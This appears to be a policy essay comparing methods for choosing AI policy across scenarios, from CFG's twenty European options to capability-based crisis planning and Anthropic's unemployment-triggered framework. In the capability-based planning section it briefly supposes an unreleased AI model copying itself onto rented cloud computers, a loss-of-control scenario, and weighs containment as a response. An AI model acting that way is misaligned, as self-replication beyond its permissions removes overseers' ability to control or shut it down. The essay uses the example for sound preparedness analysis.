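A government could test its own exercises at fairly low cost. Suppose departments submit 120 spending proposals in a year. The finance ministry selects 60 at random, and the teams responsible stress-test them against the AI scenarios. The other 60 teams discuss their proposals for the same amount of time without scenarios, which addresses the main weakness of the freight workshops. The ministry then counts how many teams in each group change their proposal before the final decision.

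If 30% of the scenario teams and 10% of the others made changes, a trial of this size would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller effect would require more proposals, so the ministry might have to continue the trial for several years. It should also record what the teams changed, to distinguish rewording a paragraph about risk from moving €50 million.

The trial would show whether scenarios alter decisions. To find out whether the new decisions were better, auditors would have to return years later and compare what each revised plan cost with an estimate of what the original would have cost. They could do this only if the ministry had kept the original proposals.

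## Choosing AI policy across scenarios

Officials who have worked through a set of AI scenarios still have to choose a policy. According to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, the ideal policy would work in every scenario. Most policies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

Checking policies this way soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis cites a study by Hua and Belfield of whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their five uncertainties gave 486 combinations, so they judged the law against each uncertainty separately. But a combination can matter more than any single uncertainty. For example, fast progress may be welcome if AI is easy to control and disastrous if it is not.

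### Preparing too early or too late

People who want governments to prepare now often argue that preparing too much costs less than preparing too little. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, set out both sides. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.)

If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, but could use all of them in the meantime.

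However, money spent on a speculative future cannot be spent on present problems. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and hamper defensive uses of today's AI. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so these losses are easy to overlook when compared with a vividly imagined disaster. The argument for caution also sets no clear limit on spending, because a big enough catastrophe can justify almost any amount.

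The two sides are partly talking about different policies. The case for preparing early relies on testing facilities and expert staff, which cost little beyond their budgets. The case against is mostly about regulation, which also means losing whatever companies would otherwise have built. A government could accept both arguments by setting up a testing laboratory early and holding off on a licensing law.

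Sarma and colleagues make a similar division. They recommend some investments whatever the timeline, including technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. These should remain useful even if a new kind of AI replaces today's. Other policies depend on the timeline. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near term is assuming that powerful AI is close, while one that waits to see how the labour market adjusts is assuming that it is not. Governments should state such assumptions and plan when to review them.

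### What should trigger a policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy respond to AI capabilities once they have been demonstrated, before they are in wide use. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so governments need access to test models before release. Governments should also assume the shortest plausible timeline, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building a testing programme too soon.

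Economic policy can respond to visible effects, such as job losses and falling wages. But retraining schemes and new benefit systems take years to legislate and set up, so governments have to build them before they know whether they will need them.

Support for innovation should continue whatever the timeline, because research programmes take years to mature and stopping and starting them is expensive. This is the least convincing of the three recommendations, because it assumes that faster national progress in AI is good in every scenario. In the British Take-Off scenario, officials dismiss the warning signs because of rivalry between America and China, and more public money for the race could make that worse. Sarma and colleagues themselves mention a dispute over whether the race is the greater danger.

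They suggest two signs that governments should reconsider longer timelines: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and the automation of more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to challenge it for years, and policy did not change dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and people dispute their significance once AI crosses them.

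That history could equally support stronger commitments. No government acted when AI passed a bar examination, but none had promised to. A compromise would be to commit in advance to a deadline for deciding rather than to a particular decision. When an indicator crosses the threshold, a minister could have 60 days to adopt a prepared plan or publish the reasons for rejecting it.

### Twenty options for Europe

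CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies that it says perform well in all five of CFG's scenarios. Seven staff members independently scored more than forty candidate policies from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and described in words how well each would perform in each scenario. They also gave their overall confidence in each policy and picked a personal top ten. If at least three members saw serious risks in particular scenarios, the team marked the policy as potentially controversial, but this did not rule it out.

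For example, one of the twenty options is to create "special compute zones", which would give data centres fast permits on suitable sites, such as coal plants that are closing and already have large grid connections. Another is to invest in factories, robotics and industrial data that AI companies will need, so that Europe has something to bargain with.

| Scenario | Special compute zones | AI-ready industries |
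|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable for using AI efficiently | Useful for profiting from wider use |
| Big AI | Essential as an alternative to foreign providers | Most valuable, because Europe is more than a customer |
| Arms Race | Critical | Important for bargaining with AI powers |
| Diplomacy | Important for hosting secure verification | Helpful in negotiations |
| Takeoff | Critical | Less relevant, because automation may bypass these industries |

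The zones look robust, and even the weakest verdict on them is favourable, but the verdicts are worded without a common scale. A zone might be worth very little if demand for computing levelled off in the Plateau scenario. CFG argues that this risk is small because private investors would pay for most of the construction and would build only if they expected customers. However, reserving a grid connection for a data centre makes it unavailable to other users, such as a steelworks.

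The list includes the industrial option even though it is "less relevant" in Takeoff, the scenario with the most abrupt change. Choosing it may make sense only if Takeoff is unlikely, but CFG gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

The test also holds the five futures fixed while the policies change. CFG acknowledges that today's choices affect which futures are possible, and more computing power in Europe could speed up the race. To address this, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their forecasts would change under different policies. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a policy would raise or lower that chance.

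A more serious problem is that CFG's staff scored the policies one at a time, and CFG concedes that its method does not capture how they depend on one another. CFG itself warns governments against picking individual items, because a European research institute for AI, for instance, would need computing power from the zones. A finance minister who can afford ten of the twenty policies cannot tell from the scores which ten would still work together.

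### What a government must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government would have to do in an emergency, an approach borrowed from defence and disaster planning. Planning for one likely event had left Britain poorly prepared for a similar one. An influenza pandemic topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms.

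Their pilot, published in August 2026, covers four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no axes. The cyber axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations and preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted.

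Choosing the axes first makes the team's bias easier to see. When American emergency planners wrote 15 national scenarios in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed their list of necessary capabilities. Four threats with eight combinations each should produce 32 AI scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues report 28 for the pilot in one place and 29 in another.

They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, they first ask three yes-or-no questions about the capability:

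- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

Raters then score the measure's effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. For example, an unreleased AI model might copy itself to rented computers. A rater would consider whether anyone could order the cloud provider to shut those computers down, whether that would stop the model, and which innocent customers would lose service. The rating applies to the earliest moment when the government would know it should act and could reach the target.

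Finally, they apply five decision rules. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions.

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| No-regret | At least partly effective, without severe harm to others |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe harm to others |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, and costs only money and effort |
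| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, with no substitute |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

### Why the decisive-only rule changes the ranking

Under most of the rules, the leading capabilities are mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start building these capabilities before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

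The decisive-only rule gives a different ranking. Cutting off deployed AI comes first with 0.32, which corresponds to nine of the 28 scenarios in the library, while institutional mobilisation scores only 0.04, which corresponds to one.

Coordination helps a little in almost any crisis but rarely ends one. Containment, which means cutting off an AI system, is useful less often but can stop a crisis. If coordination were useful in 24 of the 28 scenarios and containment in 12, coordination would lead by 86% to 43% under the no-regret rule. Containment would still rank higher under the decisive-only rule if it were decisive in nine scenarios and coordination in one. A government that ranked capabilities only by how often they help could end up with good coordination but no way to shut down an AI system.

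Agreement among the other rules is also weaker evidence than it appears. All five require a capability to be at least partly effective. Any scenario that counts under the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule must also count under the no-regret rule, so the definitions alone produce some of the similarity between the rankings. The worst-case rule relies on only seven scenarios.

The pilot also covers only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team rated each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method and treat the ranking as tentative. A full exercise with 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would require 1,820 ratings, or a multiple of that if more than one expert rated each combination. The team acknowledges that, without weights, the choice of scenarios also determines the result. Every scenario fits at least two of the Government Office for Science's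 five futures, but the set as a whole fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

One tentative finding is that 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. This is a problem for any ranking, because buying only the top few capabilities might achieve almost nothing. Choosing ten of CFG's twenty options has the same problem.

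### Testing a policy inside one story

A policy can rate well even if it is missing a necessary step. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, tries to find such gaps by writing a detailed story in which the policy succeeds, and explains the method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether each actor has a reason to do what the plan requires. If nobody can write a plausible story in which the policy solves the problem, the policy probably needs more work.

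Retraining is one of its examples. In past waves of automation, displaced workers moved into new jobs. In a story where AI does all office work, displaced workers might move into manual jobs, but the writer then has to ask how soon AI researchers would automate those too. A writer who only rated retraining as "useful in a fast scenario" would never have to ask this.

The method changed the group's own plans. The writers wanted America and China to agree on a pause before AI could program better than any human. They realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave that work a higher priority in their actual recommendations.

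A policy may also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a company has AI that makes its research 50 times faster but may be impossible to control, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would probably not decide what the company does. AI Futures Project accepts that liability might help in another scenario, such as one about criminal misuse. Supporters of liability then have to say how likely that scenario is.

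Passing the test is weak evidence that a policy is robust, because the story follows a single path. AI Futures Project warns that writers can become attached to their scenario and overconfident about parts they skipped. One reader objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be unrealistic.

Games partly address this by letting other people supply the reactions, so the designer of a policy cannot choose convenient ones. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a game in which American officials learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support.

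The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a policy pathway because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither government could follow this pathway alone.

### Policies for different levels of unemployment

AI companies have also started to match policies to scenarios. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine ideas from economists and policy researchers. Four were meant for nearly all scenarios, two for moderate disruption and three for faster change. Anthropic (2026) then published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States, which uses unemployment as its main trigger.

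| Unemployment | Examples of policies |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possible new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

The company sells the technology that may cause the disruption, so it has an interest in which remedies governments consider. But some of the proposals, such as taxes on AI use, would cost it money. The company would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, provided the rules applied to every firm.

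Some policies in the first group are meant to help later. Investment accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, but they grow slowly, so they must start early to be worth much in a crisis. Others could become harmful. Anthropic warns that measures suited to a temporary shock may make a lasting one worse by strengthening the link between income and employment.

Unemployment may reach 10% in a recession that ends in two years or on the way to an economy that needs far fewer workers, and governments can't tell which from the unemployment rate alone. Anthropic therefore wants them to also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income. Its recommendations are for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, and it does not yet endorse particular policies for the most extreme scenarios.

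### Information about costs

| Source | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues | Arguments about over- and under-preparing, without amounts |
| CFG | A difficulty score that partly reflects resources; no separate cost score |
| Mengesha and colleagues | A three-point scale for harm to others |
| AI Futures Project | No costs for the policies it discusses |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $10,000 a year per trainee; about $700 million a year for one programme |
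| Anthropic, 2026 | Evidence on individual policies; no overall cost |

None of these sources allows a comparison like RTE's. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, a capability that costs only money and effort gets the best possible score for harm, so a list of telephone numbers could score the same as a €5 billion computer network.

The $700 million is for a programme to help workers displaced by automation, which Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning modelled on American aid for workers hurt by trade. Anthropic lists the programme under moderate disruption. America's labour force is about 170 million, so a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would add 8.5 million unemployed people, and the programme would have about $82 for each. Mittal and Manning designed it to expand, but training all 8.5 million at $10,000 each would cost $85 billion a year.

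Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports a more optimistic view from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He expects that rapid growth could bring in enough tax to help displaced workers. The article notes that some economists doubt the growth figures.

Even fast growth would not guarantee the extra revenue, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%. The government collects 24 for every 100 of income. If AI increases total income by 20%, to 120, but halves the workers' share, the government collects only 23.4. Income would have to grow by more than 23% to keep revenue level, and by more still to fund any new support. The shortfall could be worse in Europe, where CFG expects some of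 the profits to go to foreign AI companies.

### Whether "no-regret" policies deserve the name

The "low-regret" label is popular because it seems to remove the need for forecasts. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* starts with a request that AI companies publish how far they have automated their own research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, supports some preparation for automated AI research despite substantial uncertainty about how much such research would speed up progress.

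But a policy can help in every future and still be a poor use of money. These invented figures show the benefits of two ways to spend €100 million, in millions of euros:

| Use of the money | Slow AI progress | Abrupt AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI crisis centre | 120 | 150 |
| Better hospitals | 180 | 160 |

The crisis centre is worth more than it costs in both futures, so it would pass a test based only on whether a policy helps. But its net benefit is €60 million lower than the hospitals' in one future and €10 million lower in the other, so choosing it would lead to regret, as usually defined, in both.

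Lists of AI policies rarely include other uses of public money, such as hospitals. CFG compares its options with other AI and economic policies, and Mengesha and colleagues compare capabilities with one another. A finance ministry needs costs because it has to compare AI policies with everything else it could fund.

The label is most convincing for very cheap measures. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. They consider both steps relatively budget-neutral, so taking them means giving up little else. A large crisis centre would need a separate justification, because its first ten staff will probably be more useful than its next hundred.

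### When change outruns the trigger

As with the Dutch dikes, a trigger works only if it leaves the government enough time to respond. Suppose a new benefit system takes three years to build and must be ready when unemployment reaches 10%. If unemployment rises by one percentage point a year, the government has to start building at 7%. If it rises by two points a year, the government should have started at 4%, which is below today's level in Anthropic's framework.

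Unemployment can rise much faster than that. During the pandemic, the American rate jumped from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, with no monthly figure near 10% in between. According to Anthropic, many states took months to pay emergency extensions of unemployment benefits, and existing triggers for longer benefits can act late and unevenly. It suggests making the extensions automatic and uniform across states.

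Security responses have the same weakness. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, 62% of the combinations rated for loss of control, and 36% of those rated for cyber attacks, involved a capability that governments would need but could not improvise. These provisional figures support preparing in advance, but the method does not show when to invest. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting immediately with measures that governments can complete quickly, because the shortest forecasts leave too little time for many of the others.

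Governments can do the slowest part of providing emergency benefits in advance. Upgrading a payment system might cost $2 billion and take three years, while the benefits themselves might cost $100 billion a year. A government could do the upgrade now and start the benefits only if a preset trigger is met. If the crisis never came, it would have overspent by $2 billion minus whatever the better system saved in ordinary years.

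An unemployment benefit system that calculates payments only from previous wages would help in a recession but would pay nothing to young people who had never found a job. This group could become large if AI permanently reduced the need for workers. Anthropic suggests that benefits should move towards a common minimum when unemployment lasts for years. A government could make that change quickly if its payment system could already reach people without a wage record.
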